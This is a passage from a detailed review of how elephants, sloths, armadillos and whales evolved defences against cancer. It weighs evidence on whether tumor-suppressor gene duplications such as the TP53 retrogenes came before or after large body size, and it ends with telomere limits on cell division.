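Nine genes are too few to support that conclusion, as the paper acknowledges. They belonged to ten enriched pathways. If each pathway had a 15% chance of being related to cancer, all ten would be unrelated by chance about one time in five. The lineage may also have evolved defences that do not involve extra genes. As its body mass increased from 0.26 kg to 17 kg, it may have needed less new protection than the relative increase suggests, since early deaths from cancer are rare in very small animals and may still have been uncommon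 at 17 kg.

The branch exists only if aardvarks are more closely related to elephants than to tenrecs, which biologists dispute. Seiffert (2007), in *A new estimate of afrotherian phylogeny*, found this grouping only after adding extinct species, and the result depended on which species he left out. Puttick and Thomas also placed aardvarks next to the elephants' group, but they say the general consensus places aardvarks with the small insect-eaters.

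If that consensus is right, aardvarks and the ancestors of elephants evolved larger bodies independently. The whole increase from 0.26 kg to 25 kg would fall on the Paenungulata branch, along with the 28 duplications and perhaps a few more. That single branch would show nearly 100-fold growth and weak signs of new defences, rather than a large increase without new defences followed by a small increase with a few.

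### Duplications after elephants were large

Some duplications seem to have happened after elephants had stopped evolving larger bodies. Cancer-related pathways made up 53% of the enriched pathways on the branch leading only to the African savanna elephant and 41% on the Asian elephant's branch. Both species descend from ancestors that already weighed several tonnes, and Vazquez and Lynch estimate that both became slightly smaller. If the dates are right, elephants kept acquiring tumor suppressors long after they had become large, as expected if large size came first and defences evolved slowly afterwards.

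An anonymous reviewer of Vazquez and Lynch's paper doubted these dates because several of the same genes appeared to have duplicated separately in African and Asian elephants but not in their extinct relatives. The reviewer suspected that this pattern came from the extinct animals' fragmentary genomes, and asked whether Vazquez and Lynch really meant that elephants gain and lose tumor suppressors quickly.

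Vazquez and Lynch replied that they did not. DNA from mammoths and mastodons has gaps, so an extra copy may be missing from the sequence even though the animal had it. The method then dates the duplication too late, assigning it to the living species. They added that such gaps should affect all kinds of genes equally and so should not create a false excess of tumor suppressors. This is a reasonable defence of the percentages but not of the dates, which are the evidence needed to show that elephants acquired these defences after evolving large bodies.

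The manatee is further evidence that some dates are too late. Vazquez and Lynch list STK11, BRD7 and CD14 among the genes duplicated only in elephants and their extinct relatives, but when they checked the sequences by hand, they found well-preserved extra copies of all three in the manatee. Either the genes duplicated twice, or they duplicated before the elephant and manatee lines separated, when the animals weighed no more than about 300 kg.

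### A fall in risk that nobody observed

Vazquez and Lynch estimated the ancestors' lifespans, and therefore their intrinsic cancer risk K, from body mass. So the reductions in cancer risk they report for each branch are not a second line of evidence that size and defences changed together.

In their results, lifespan rises roughly with mass to the power of 0.2. K is proportional to mass times the sixth power of lifespan, so it rises with mass to the power of 1 + 6 × 0.2:

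K ∝ D^2.2

where D is body mass. On the Tethytheria branch, mass rose 11.8-fold and K therefore rose about 230-fold. On the Pseudoungulata branch, the 67-fold growth gives a rise of more than 10,000-fold. The same exponent reproduces the reported change on the other branches of the elephant line, so K contains no information that mass does not.

To infer a fall in cancer risk from this rise in K, Vazquez and Lynch assume that cancer rates stay at about 5% whatever an animal's size. This assumption rules out a period in which cancer rates rose as bodies grew larger, which is the evidence that would show size came first. The calculation would give a reduction in risk on every branch where bodies grew, even if many animals on that branch were dying of cancer.

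The anonymous reviewer asked Vazquez and Lynch to make clear that these risks were statistically predicted, not measured. In response, they explained which lifespans were observed and which were estimated from body mass. The assumption of a steady cancer rate is at least partly testable in living animals, and autopsy records offer some support for it, but it can't be tested in a 300-kg animal that lived tens of millions of years ago.

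### Poor genomes and dead genes

The evidence from small Afrotherians depends on the lowest-quality genomes in the study. In the Vazquez and Lynch preprint, 24% of the genes found in the elephant shrew appeared to have duplicates, as did 20% in the golden mole and 13% in the tenrec, compared with 7% in the African savanna elephant and 6% in the rock hyrax. Elephant shrews are unlikely to have more than three times as many duplicated genes as elephants. Vazquez and Lynch found that lower-quality genomes had more apparent duplicates, even after correcting for broken genes.

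For this reason they decided to exclude the golden mole and the elephant shrew from the pathway analysis, although the published table still includes results for both. Excluding them would not remove the problem, because the duplications on the branch to tenrecs and golden moles are those that the two species appear to share, and both genomes are poor. If certain genes tend to break up in poor genomes, perhaps because they are long or contain repeated sequences, the same false duplicates could appear in both species and seem inherited from their common ancestor. Better genomes could weaken the main evidence that small animals often acquire extra tumor suppressors.

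It is also uncertain whether the duplicated genes in small species do anything. Cells make RNA from the genes they use, and Vazquez and Lynch used RNA data to show that many of the duplicates were active in the African savanna elephant and the manatee, but they had no such data from tenrecs, golden moles, elephant shrews, hyraxes or aardvarks.

Some of the elephant's copies may also be nonfunctional. Gorbunova, one of the reviewers, asked Vazquez and Lynch to check whether the duplicates could still produce working proteins. They examined 16 genes by hand for premature stop codons, mutations that end a protein too early. They found them in nine of the elephant's 11 copies of CNOT11, seven of its nine copies of MAD2L1 and nine of its 19 copies of TP53. All the extra manatee copies of BUB3, which helps chromosomes separate correctly, also had them.

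These copies stayed in the analysis because a damaged gene can still be useful. One elephant copy of the gene LIF lacks the usual starting point for its protein, but cells use a later starting point to produce a working protein that makes them more likely to die when their DNA is damaged. Other damaged genes can act through their RNA alone. The objection still applies to most of the duplicates, since nobody has tested them individually, and a gene that stopped working soon after it duplicated cannot have helped the animals evolve larger bodies.

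The search is also better at finding recent duplications. The program that Vazquez and Lynch used works best on sequences that are more than 90% identical. An old copy has had more time to change, so the program is more likely to miss it or match it with a different human gene. This may help explain why the two oldest branches on the line to elephants have so few duplicates. The method also dates duplicates too late if manatees later lost them. A genome from Steller's sea cow, a giant, recently extinct relative of the manatee, might have revealed some of these, but Vazquez and Lynch did not have one.

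False duplicates in small animals exaggerate the evidence that defences often arise without large bodies, while missed and misplaced duplicates hide early defences on the line to elephants. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

### One lineage or hundreds of duplications

Even with perfect genomes, the study would have few independent cases of large bodies evolving to compare. Fossils indicate that hyraxes, sea cows and elephants each evolved giants separately, but the study had no genomes from the giant hyraxes or Steller's sea cow. Apart from one manatee, the large animals it included were all elephants and their close relatives. The anonymous reviewer of Vazquez and Lynch argued that the data might therefore amount to a single observation, because one ancestor of sea cows and elephants could have evolved a large body and passed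 on both its size and its genes.

Vazquez and Lynch accepted that they had only one case of growth on the largest scale, but pointed out that they had hundreds of gene duplications. They argued that if all kinds of genes were equally likely to duplicate and equally likely to spread, there would be no reason for tumor suppressors to be over-represented among the duplications. They conceded that both assumptions may be false.

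Their reply supports the claim that something favoured tumor suppressors among the duplicated genes, but it does not establish that body size was the cause. The 83 duplications on the Tethytheria branch all happened in one lineage, which may have changed in many ways besides its size, so the number of genes does not make up for the lack of other lineages to compare. The widespread duplication in small Afrotherians also suggests that tumor suppressors may often duplicate for reasons unrelated to increases in body size.

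### Before, during or in response

Vazquez and Lynch describe the order of gene duplication and body growth in several ways. In the introduction, they conclude that the duplications "preceded the evolution of species with exceptionally large body sizes". In the discussion, they write that the two were "not necessarily coincident", and later that extra tumor suppressors may have lowered cancer risk "either prior to or coincident with increasing body size".

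The abstract states that duplication made larger bodies possible "by compensating for decreasing intrinsic cancer risk". "Decreasing" is probably a slip, since K increases with size. "Compensating" could mean that extra genes offset each increase in risk as it arose, or that they reduced a risk that larger bodies had already created. *Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra* (Vazquez, Pena and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on sloths and armadillos, summarises the Afrotherian result as reduced risk "coincident with pervasive duplication of tumor suppressor genes".

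Some of these statements are compatible because they refer to different periods of growth. The duplications on the Tethytheria branch coincided with growth to about 300 kg and preceded growth to four tonnes. Even "coincided" is too strong, because the evidence shows only that both changes happened somewhere on the same branch. For example, the reconstruction places the first duplication of TP53 on the Tethytheria branch, after two genes that help regulate it had duplicated on the previous branch, but it cannot show how heavy the animals were when the extra copy appeared.

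## Dating the extra TP53 copies in elephants

A family tree of species can place a gene duplication only between two forks, but the differences between the copies can date it more closely. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body*, used this method to date the elephant's extra copies of TP53. They found that the first arose about 64 million years ago and the others within about the last 40 million years, while the lineage was evolving larger bodies. However, most of the copies seem to be younger than the first four-tonne ancestors, and they may have spread for reasons unrelated to cancer.

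### How a gene tree gives dates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene changes in 0.1% of its letters every million years. Two copies both change, so they grow apart by 0.2% every million years. If copies A and B now differ in 4% of their letters, they separated about 20 million years ago. If both differ from copy C in 8%, C's line separated from theirs about 40 million years ago. In general,

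t = d ÷ (2 × r)

where t is the time since two copies separated, d is the share of letters that differ, and r is the share that changes in one copy per unit of time. Grouping the copies in this way produces a gene tree, in which some of the forks are duplications. Two duplications on the same branch of the species tree therefore get separate dates.

Genes do not change at a steady rate. Sulak and colleagues let the rate vary between branches and calibrated five splits in the evolutionary tree against published ages, so each of their dates has a margin of error. Very similar copies can also overwrite parts of each other, which makes a duplication look younger than it is.

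The method requires later copies to descend from earlier ones. The surrounding DNA shows that they do in elephants. Each retrogene lies in a long block of similar DNA, beside the same transposable elements (stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome). If cells had made every retrogene separately from RNA, the copies would have landed in unrelated surroundings. Sulak and colleagues concluded that cells made a retrogene from RNA only once, and that later copying errors duplicated the whole block.

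### One copy, a long pause, then many

Sulak and colleagues searched the genomes of 61 vertebrates, from the coelacanth to humans. All had a single normal TP53 gene, and a few groups also had one or more retrogenes. The African elephant had 19 retrogenes, far more than any other species.

| Species | TP53 retrogenes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| African savanna elephant | 19 | Assembled genome |
| Asian elephant | 12 to 17 | Short pieces of DNA matched to the African elephant's copies |
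| Woolly and Columbian mammoths | About 14 each | The same method with ancient DNA |
| American mastodon | 3 to 8 | Three pieces of ancient DNA and the shape of the gene tree |
| Rock hyrax and manatee | 1 each | Assembled genomes |

According to the gene tree, the retrogenes of elephants, hyraxes and manatees all descend from one that arose in their common ancestor about 64 million years ago, with a 95% interval of 62.3 to 66.2 million. The date is less precise than this interval suggests, because Sulak and colleagues assumed in their model that the three groups split about 64.2 million years ago, give or take a million, and a gene that all three inherited must be at least as old as the split. If the split was much earlier, as the fossil-based tree of Puttick and Thomas implies, the retrogene is older too.

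Vazquez and Lynch place the first duplication later, after hyraxes had split off. The earlier date is more convincing, because Nunney found that the retrogenes of all three groups share two small deletions that are absent from their normal TP53 genes. The simplest explanation is that one ancestral retrogene had both deletions before the groups separated. Vazquez and Lynch's search, which worked best on close matches, may have missed the hyrax's decayed copy.

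No further copies became established for about 25 million years after the first retrogene arose. The number then rose quickly after about 40 million years ago (95% interval 30.8 to 48.6 million). Nunney interprets the same tree slightly differently, placing the second copy about 10 million years after the elephant line split from the others. Under both interpretations, the lineage had only one retrogene for millions of years.

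Sulak and colleagues compared these dates with the sizes of fossil elephants and their relatives, and found that copy number and body size had increased together. They reasoned that the copies could have contributed to the elephant's cancer resistance only if they multiplied before or while body size increased. But selection can also favour a defence after a lineage has become large. The correlation is weak evidence, since any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated. The 18-million-year interval for the start of the expansion is also too wide to show whether a particular increase in size came before or after a particular copy.

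### The mastodon

Mastodons could help settle whether large bodies or the extra TP53 copies came first. Their line split from the elephants' about 25 million years ago, and Vazquez and Lynch estimate that the common ancestor weighed roughly four tonnes. If that ancestor had only a few TP53 retrogenes, the lineage must have become huge before most of the elephant's copies existed.

The mastodon DNA is too sparse to establish this. Sulak and colleagues had 518,925 short pieces of DNA from an animal that died 50,000 to 130,000 years ago, and only three matched TP53 or its retrogenes. As a rough estimate, if the pieces fell at random on a genome of three billion letters and each retrogene is about 1,200 letters long, each retrogene should produce about 0.2 matches. Eight retrogenes would then produce one or two matches on average and 19 would produce about four, so three matches could easily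 come from either number. Some of the pieces may also have come from microbes in the remains, in which case three matches would suggest more copies.

The upper figure of eight is also incomplete. Sulak and colleagues reached it by adding copies that, according to the gene tree, already existed when the elephant and mastodon lines separated. They assumed that any younger copies belonged only to elephants, and their method could not detect later duplications in the mastodon line. The estimate is therefore closer to a count for the common ancestor than for the mastodon.

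The method can miss many copies even in living species. More recent work mapped the Asian elephant's retrogenes to its chromosomes and found 29, compared with the earlier estimate of 12 to 17.

The African elephant's own copies provide better evidence. Sulak and colleagues numbered its retrogenes from 1 to 19, and Nunney notes that numbers 7 to 19 form a group that, by the Sulak team's dates, originated about 25 million years ago. The common ancestor of elephants and mastodons would then have had at most the first six retrogenes and the ancestor of that group, seven in total. At least 12 of the 19 would be younger than that four-tonne ancestor.

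These late copies cannot have helped the lineage to reach four tonnes. They may have improved its defences afterwards, as expected if size came first, or allowed later ancestors to live longer. They may also have had no effect. The first few copies are harder to date relative to body size because they appeared at some point while the lineage was growing to four tonnes. The lineage probably had only the original retrogene during its earlier growth to a few hundred kilograms.

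### Regulators first?

Experiments on mice with extra TP53 show that too much p53 can be harmful. Vazquez and Lynch suggest that elephants avoided this harm because genes that regulate TP53 duplicated first. In their reconstruction, STK11 and GTF2F1 duplicated in the common ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes. BRD7 and TP53 duplicated on the next branch, which led to elephants and sea cows. With extra regulators already in place, extra TP53 might have upset the cell's balance less, so the new copies could have persisted until selection favoured them.

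This order depends on Vazquez and Lynch's late date for the first TP53 retrogene. If the retrogene arose before hyraxes split off, it shares a branch with the duplications of STK11 and GTF2F1, and nobody can tell which came first. BRD7 would have duplicated after the retrogene arose. All three regulators would still have duplicated before the later expansion of TP53, so the suggestion could hold for most of the copies.

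Sulak and colleagues offer another reason why the copies may have been harmless. The first retrogene was probably inactive, because the stretch of DNA that now switches on one of its descendants was not yet present. Before it began to multiply, it had also acquired a mutation that cut its protein short. Cells did not need extra regulators to tolerate copies that made little or no protein. On this account, some copies gained a function later, so they were not a defence when they first appeared.

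### Do the copies do anything?

At least one of the extra copies is active. Sulak and colleagues measured RNA in elephant tissues and found between zero and eight matching pieces for most retrogenes, about 115 for retrogene 12, and about 3,000 for the normal TP53 gene. Together with earlier work, their results suggest that cells use at least five of the 19 retrogenes, some perhaps only in certain tissues.

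Sulak and colleagues then exposed skin cells from elephants, a hyrax, an aardvark and an armadillo to ultraviolet light and to drugs that damage DNA. Elephant cells generally switched on their p53 response and died at lower doses than the other animals' cells. When the researchers used small pieces of RNA to silence the retrogenes without silencing normal TP53, the response to damage weakened. Adding retrogene 12 to mouse cells made them modestly more likely to die after damage.

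In other experiments, *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* found that a retrogene's protein can trigger cell death at the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. This retrogene may not be a second working copy, because Sulak and colleagues told their reviewers that a "retrogene 9" described earlier by the same research group had the same sequence as their own retrogene 12.

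The reviewers asked how the *number* of copies could explain elephants' low cancer rates if a single retrogene accounts for most of the effect. If one copy provides the protection, we also need to know when that copy began to work, and the growth in the total number of copies is weak evidence for that date.

Nunney found that the DNA that switches on retrogene 12, part of a transposable element, lies beside most of retrogenes 7 to 19, but not beside 1 to 6 or the retrogenes of hyraxes and manatees. The earliest copies therefore lacked it. Retrogene 12 became a separate copy within the last 25 million years or so, when animals in the lineage already weighed several tonnes, although the ancestor of its group may have been active earlier. Cells from African savanna elephants and Asian elephants are unusually sensitive, so the sensitivity probably evolved before the two lines separated seven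 or eight million years ago. For retrogene 12, the best-tested copy, the evidence fits large size evolving first at least as well as it fits the other orders.

LIF6, the elephant copy of LIF that makes damaged cells more likely to die, may have had a similar history. LIF began to duplicate before elephants split from hyraxes and manatees, but LIF6 was a broken copy that seems to have regained a function only in the elephant line, around the time large bodies evolved.

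### Copies that spread by chance

If Nunney is right that the retrogenes spread mainly by genetic drift, the match between copy number and body size is no evidence of selection against cancer.

Part of the argument for drift is that no duplicate was ever a complete spare that could take over when mutations disabled normal TP53. The normal elephant p53 protein has 390 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Nunney traced deletions through the gene tree and found that the ancestral retrogene could code for only about the first 157 before it duplicated in the elephant line. Fourteen of the 19 copies now code for 88 or fewer.

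The experiments suggest that a shortened protein might still assist normal p53, but this is a weaker defence than an independent gene. If the retrogenes work only through normal TP53, a cell that loses TP53 also loses their protection. The retrogenes could still lower cancer risk by making damaged cells die sooner, before they collect more mutations.

Nunney also looked for signs of selection in the parts of the retrogenes that might still make protein. The test calculates the ratio of protein-altering mutations to silent ones, adjusted for how often each kind could occur. In a dead gene the ratio should be about 1. A ratio well below 1 means that selection has preserved the protein, and a ratio above 1 can mean that selection has favoured changes to it. The ratio was 1.20 in the parts that might still make protein, which is not reliably different from 1, and 0.90 in the parts that could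 not.

A more detailed test did find two positions in the potentially useful part where selection seemed to have favoured changes. But it also found one in the dead part, where selection on the protein was impossible, so Nunney thinks such results are probably false positives. Other researchers had reported that selection preserved some of the retrogenes. Nunney objects that they analysed only about 62% of the sequence and left out most of the part that might still make protein.

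The timing of the duplications fits drift too. If every copy is equally likely to duplicate, the average number grows exponentially:

n = e^(λ × t)

where n is the expected number of copies after t years, starting from one, and λ is the rate at which each copy gives rise to another that spreads to the whole population. Nunney estimates λ at 4.6 in 100 million per year. Starting with one copy 60 million years ago, drift would produce about five copies by the time mastodons split off and about 16 today. It would also explain the long pause at the beginning.

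This agreement gives the model only limited support, because Nunney calculated the rate from the same copy numbers that the model reproduces. A separate measurement of how often this block of DNA duplicates would be a much better test. Nunney adds that African forest elephants have more than 20 retrogenes even though they became smaller after separating from savanna elephants. This counts against the idea that copy number closely follows size, but forest elephants are still large enough to benefit from their ancestors' defences.

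Nunney's argument is strongest against the claim that selection favoured all 19 copies. Selection could still have favoured one or a few, and a test that combines all 19 could easily miss selection on one. Sulak and colleagues had already suggested that the number of copies might rise by chance while selection preserved a few working ones. They and Nunney therefore disagree less about retrogene 12 than about the other 18 copies.

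### Protection for sperm

Selection may also have favoured the extra copies because they protected sperm from heat, as *Uncoupling elephant TP53 and cancer* (Vollrath, 2023) proposes. Most male mammals keep their testes a few degrees cooler than the rest of the body, because heat damages the DNA of developing sperm, but elephants' testes stay inside the body. A bull's resting temperature is around 36 to 37°C, but one implanted sensor recorded about 40°C in blood flowing to the ear during activity, and briefly 44°C when the animal ran up a slope.

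The p53 protein helps cells repair damaged DNA and eliminates cells that cannot be repaired, so extra copies of its gene might have improved sperm quality. Vollrath argues that selection for this would be stronger than selection against cancer, which often kills animals after they have finished breeding. Larger bodies would also have made the testes harder to cool, so this proposal, like the cancer explanation, predicts that copy number rises with body size. Evidence that the two rose at the same time therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations.

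Whales offer some support for Vollrath's hypothesis. They are large and have internal testes, but a network of blood vessels cools the testes, and whales have no extra TP53 copies. Hyraxes and manatees, which belong to the same group of mammals as elephants, also inherited internal testes, but they each have only one TP53 retrogene. Internal testes alone evidently do not lead to many copies, though Vollrath could reply that only elephants combine internal testes with a huge body and life on hot land.

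Nobody has shown that the retrogenes protect elephant sperm. Vollrath's first suggested test is to measure how hot the testes become. Other mechanisms could explain how elephants cope with heat. *Heat Shock Related Protein Expression in Abdominal Testes of Asian Elephant* notes that elephants produce sperm normally without a cooling system, and examines heat-shock proteins, which help other proteins keep their shape. More p53 could even harm sperm production. Sulak and colleagues cite experiments in which male mice with many extra copies became nearly infertile because their developing sperm cells died.

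In *Thermal stress, p53 structures and learning from elephants*, Karakostis, Padariya and colleagues (2024) used computer models to study how heat affects the retrogene proteins. Normally a protein called MDM2 attaches to p53 and marks it for destruction. In the models, some retrogene proteins attached to MDM2 less well at 42°C than at 36°C, so heat might let them accumulate. But the study did not include tests on sperm. One of the modelled proteins, from retrogene 12, also did not attach to MDM2 at all when Sulak and colleagues tested it in human cells, so a change in binding at warm temperatures would matter little for it.

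Besides sperm, the placenta is another possible link to reproduction. *Peto’s paradox and elephant TP53 retrogenes* (2025) also argues for a reproductive explanation and lists the placenta among its subjects. Sulak and colleagues found retrogene 12 active in the placenta, but also in skin and fat, so where it is active does not show why it spread.

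## Other lineages: sloths and armadillos, whales, and the telomere limit

Elephants are only one lineage, so the order in which their genes and bodies changed may not be typical. Sloths and baleen whales also evolved giant species. In both groups, as in elephants, some changes in tumor-suppressor genes are older than the largest animals, but it is unclear how large the animals already were when the genes changed. The best candidate for a defence that evolved before large bodies is a limit on how often body cells can divide, which many mammals may have inherited from a small common ancestor.

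### Sloths, anteaters and armadillos

Sloths, anteaters and armadillos make up a group called Xenarthra. Living sloths weigh about 5 kg and the largest living armadillos weigh 33 kg, but some of their extinct relatives were far bigger. The ground sloth *Megatherium* weighed nearly four tonnes, and *Glyptodon*, an armadillo the size of a small car, weighed more than 800 kg.

Vazquez and colleagues searched eight xenarthran genomes for duplicated genes, using much the same method as the elephant study, and traced most of the duplications to three old branches. They also collected autopsy records from living species.

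| Branch leading to | Duplicated genes | Cancer-related pathways among those enriched | Tumors found in living descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All xenarthrans | 149 | 26 of 92 | 9 in 644 autopsies (1.4%) |
| Sloths and anteaters | 147 | 8 of 13 | 7 in 311 (2.2%) |
| Armadillos | 139 | 0 of 1 | 2 in 333 (0.6%) |

At the chance rate of about 15% from the elephant study, we would expect about 14 of the 92 pathways on the oldest branch and two of the 13 on the branch to sloths and anteaters to be cancer-related. Both branches have more than that. On the oldest branch, several of the enriched pathways control p53 and the death of damaged cells. However, Vazquez and colleagues used a lenient threshold, a false discovery rate of 25%, so about a quarter of the enriched pathways could be false positives.

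*Megatherium* belonged to the sloth line, so it would have inherited the duplications from both branches. *Glyptodon* would have inherited only those from the common ancestor of all xenarthrans. Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the duplications came before large bodies and may have made them possible. They suggest that the extra genes were an exaptation, a trait that evolves for one reason, or for none, and later proves useful for something else.

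This conclusion depends on the size of the common ancestor, and the paper is inconsistent about it. One passage places the duplications before large bodies evolved, but the paper's closing section describes Xenarthra as a group with large ancestors. The paper also reports a sharp reduction in cancer risk on the oldest branch. As in the elephant study, such reductions are inferred from reconstructed body size, so a branch shows one only if body size increased along it. The 149 duplications therefore seem to have happened on a branch where bodies had already begun to get larger, but long before the four-tonne sloths, much as in the elephant lineage.

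The search was also much better at finding old duplications than recent ones. Only two of the eight genomes were high quality, those of the nine-banded armadillo and Hoffmann's two-toed sloth. In the other six, Vazquez and colleagues looked for extra copies of genes that had duplicated in those two species, so they could not find duplications unique to the rest. They had no nuclear genome from *Megatherium* or *Glyptodon*. Giant sloths may have gained many more tumor suppressors as they grew, and the search would have missed them. The early duplications may have helped these animals become giants, but nobody knows whether they were enough.

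Vazquez and colleagues extend their argument to elephants by citing a burst of tumor-suppressor duplication in the small common ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes. The burst came long before sea cows weighing 8 to 10 tonnes and extinct elephant relatives weighing up to 16 tonnes evolved. This is weak support, because Vazquez and Lynch had found hardly more cancer-related pathways on that branch than chance would produce.

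### Nine tumors in 644 autopsies

Vazquez and Lynch assumed a steady cancer rate for the elephant's ancestors and relatives, but Vazquez and colleagues counted tumors in xenarthrans. They found nine, equal to 1.4% of the autopsies, compared with an average of 17.6% in other placental mammals. They counted benign tumors as well as malignant ones, and both armadillo tumors, a leiomyoma and a bronchial adenoma, were of kinds that are usually benign.

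We would expect such low cancer rates in small animals if defences came first, but the animals could also have kept their protection from larger ancestors, as birds may have. Two-toed sloths weigh about 5.5 kg and belong to a branch of sloths whose average mass was 236 kg, so their ancestors were probably much heavier.

Tumor rates also do not follow the gene counts. Armadillos had fewer tumors than sloths and anteaters, even though only sloths and anteaters gained the second set of cancer-related duplications. With nine tumors in total, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the second set reduced cancer.

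Most of the species had few autopsies. Vazquez and colleagues found no tumors in 25 maned three-toed sloths, but even if the true rate were 5%, a sample that size would have no tumors more than a quarter of the time. They note that in other mammals, almost every species with more than 82 records had at least one case of cancer, and only the giant anteater and the nine-banded armadillo exceeded that number here. Combining the species gives stronger evidence, because a 5% rate would produce about 32 tumors in 644 autopsies, and only nine were found.

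Age at death is a more serious problem. Of the armadillo records, 153 came from a leprosy research colony, where staff infected many of the animals and killed them to collect tissue. None of the 153 had a tumor, but many may have died well before old age. Excluding the colony raises the xenarthran rate only to about 1.8%. But the other animals may also have died young, and the comparison with other mammals does not adjust for age. If cancer risk rises with the sixth power of age, the whole 12-fold difference could arise if xenarthrans died at about two-thirds of the age of other mammals, relative to lifespan. If risk rises with the fourth power, they would have to die at about half the age.

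Experiments on cells avoid this problem. Vazquez and colleagues exposed skin cells to the DNA-damaging drug mitomycin C. Cells from an armadillo, an anteater and a sloth underwent programmed cell death at lower doses than cells from a hyrax, an aardvark, a human and a bat, though elephant cells were even more sensitive. Since armadillos, anteaters and sloths (the three xenarthran groups) share this sensitivity, they may have inherited it from their common ancestor, which would make it an old defence that works in living animals. The evidence is thin, because each species was represented by cells from a single individual, and nobody has shown that the duplicated genes cause the sensitivity.

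Slow cell division may also help protect sloths from cancer. Their cells took about 65 hours longer to double in number than those of other mammals, which could allow more time to repair DNA. Armadillo and anteater cells doubled at ordinary speeds, so slow division cannot explain why armadillos have so few tumors.

### Whales before they were giants

Whales descend from land mammals that returned to the sea about 50 million years ago. They split into toothed whales, such as dolphins and sperm whales, and baleen whales, which filter food from the water and include the blue whale. The common ancestor of all living baleen whales lived more than 20 million years ago, but fossils suggest that enormous baleen whales appeared only within about the last five million years. A change in that ancestor would therefore have happened long before any whale grew as large as the blue whale.

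Whales lack the elephant's many copies of TP53 (*A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto's Paradox*), so researchers have looked for changes in other genes. Tejada-Martinez, de Magalhães and Opazo (2021), in *Positive selection and gene duplications in tumour suppressor genes*, studied 1,077 tumor suppressors in seven whales and eight other mammals, and were able to test 362 of them for selection. Selection appeared to favour changes in one gene in the ancestor of all whales and in six genes in the ancestor of baleen whales. They found no such genes in the ancestor of toothed whales, a group that includes the gigantic sperm whale.

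The six baleen genes changed long before the largest baleen whales evolved, which fits the view that defences came first. But selection may have favoured these changes for reasons unrelated to cancer. Tejada-Martinez and colleagues point out that mutations in one of the six, DSC3, can cause hair loss, and that two others help blood vessels develop. Whales both lost their hair and adapted to diving.

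Tejada-Martinez and colleagues also estimated how quickly whales gained and lost copies of tumor suppressors. The rates are per gene per million years:

- 0.00022 on the branch leading to all whales
- 0.00015 in toothed whales
- 0.0019 in baleen whales

Tumor suppressor genes were gained and lost more than eight times as fast in baleen whales as in the whale ancestor, but we cannot tell from this rate whether the faster turnover came before gigantism. The rate covers the whole baleen group, including the separate branches leading to the minke and the bowhead, the two baleen species in the study, so some of the changes may be recent. Differences in the quality of those two genomes could also be mistaken for gains and losses. The researchers measured only tumor suppressors, so other genes may have changed just as fast.

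Other studies find signs of selection at several stages of whale evolution. *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer* (Tollis and colleagues, 2019) found them in cancer-related genes across all whales, in baleen whales, and in the humpback lineage, where the genes included 33 that are often mutated in human cancers. This suggests that defences kept changing after baleen whales split into separate lineages, so early changes may not have given the giants all the protection they needed.

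*A phylogenomic analysis of the role and timing of molecular adaptation* found at least 12 genes for DNA repair or cancer suppression under selection in the baleen lineage. It suggests that these genes may have changed in response to the cancer risk of a huge body or to sun damage to whales' skin at the surface. If sunlight was the cause, the genes could have changed before whales grew large and protected larger whales only by accident.

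To look for genetic changes linked to more recent increases in body size, *The genome of the pygmy right whale illuminates the evolution of rorquals* compared three pairs of large and small baleen whales: bowhead and pygmy right whale, fin and minke whale, and blue and Rice's whale. Of the 1,266 genes tested, 89 in the first pair, 95 in the second and 74 in the third had a higher rate of protein-altering changes than of silent ones. Six genes met this criterion in all three pairs. If the results for each pair were independent, we would expect fewer than one such gene by chance.

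However, some genes change quickly in every lineage, so they would turn up repeatedly whatever the animals' size. Comparing two living species also does not show which one changed. A difference between a blue whale and a Rice's whale could mean that the blue whale's defences improved or that the smaller whale's decayed. The researchers found published links to cancer for five of the six genes, but such links are easy to find because so many genes affect cell growth. Whales therefore provide some evidence of early changes and weaker evidence of later ones, but little proof that either kind prevents cancer.

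### A limit on cell division

A much older defence, the limit that telomeres place on cell division, may not require extra genes. Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes. A cell cannot copy the end of a chromosome, so its telomeres get shorter each time it divides. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing or dies. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild telomeres, but most large mammals switch it off in body cells soon after embryonic development, according to *Sex and population mediate the 'fast growth–short telomere' association*.

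With telomerase off, a line of mutated cells may run out of divisions before it can form a dangerous tumor. About 90% of human tumors escape this limit by switching telomerase back on, and the rest lengthen their telomeres in another way (Vedelek, Maddali and colleagues, 2020, *TERT promoter alterations could provide a solution for Peto's paradox in rodents*). The limit can also do harm. Mice bred without a working telomerase gene resisted skin cancer but had more tumors overall, perhaps because their stem cells also lost telomerase and their immune systems weakened.

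*Telomerase activity coevolves with body mass not lifespan* (Seluanov et al., 2007) compared 15 rodent species. As Nunney recounts, the two largest, the capybara and the beaver, had almost no telomerase activity in their body tissues, while all the small species had high levels. Lifespan made no difference. Because capybaras and beavers are only distantly related, Nunney infers that each lineage switched telomerase off independently. On this evidence alone, the telomere limit looks like a defence that evolves together with large bodies or after them.

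A wider comparison suggests that the telomere limit is much older. In *Comparative biology of mammalian telomeres*, Gomes, Ryder and colleagues (2011) measured telomeres and telomerase in cultured cells from more than 60 mammal species and reconstructed their ancestral state. They concluded that the ancestral mammal had short telomeres and switched-off telomerase, as humans do. By their count, smaller, shorter-lived species later switched telomerase back on five to seven separate times.

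The platypus, whose line split from other mammals early, has active telomerase. *Cumulative stress in research animals* notes that fish, amphibians and reptiles also have active telomerase, in body tissues and throughout life. The telomere limit therefore probably arose after the platypus line split off but before placental mammals diversified. Early placental mammals were small, so if this reconstruction is right, elephants, whales and other large mammals inherited a defence that evolved long before their ancestors were large.

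Why would a small animal have needed the limit? Gomes and colleagues suggest that it evolved when mammals became warm-blooded, because a warmer body caused more mutations. But the body must also use resources to protect short telomeres from oxidation, a form of chemical damage. A small animal with a short life may do better without the limit and the protection it requires. Small mammals today are warm-blooded too, so the explanation works only if the limit's disadvantages later came to outweigh its benefits for some of them.

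### Was the limit really ancestral?

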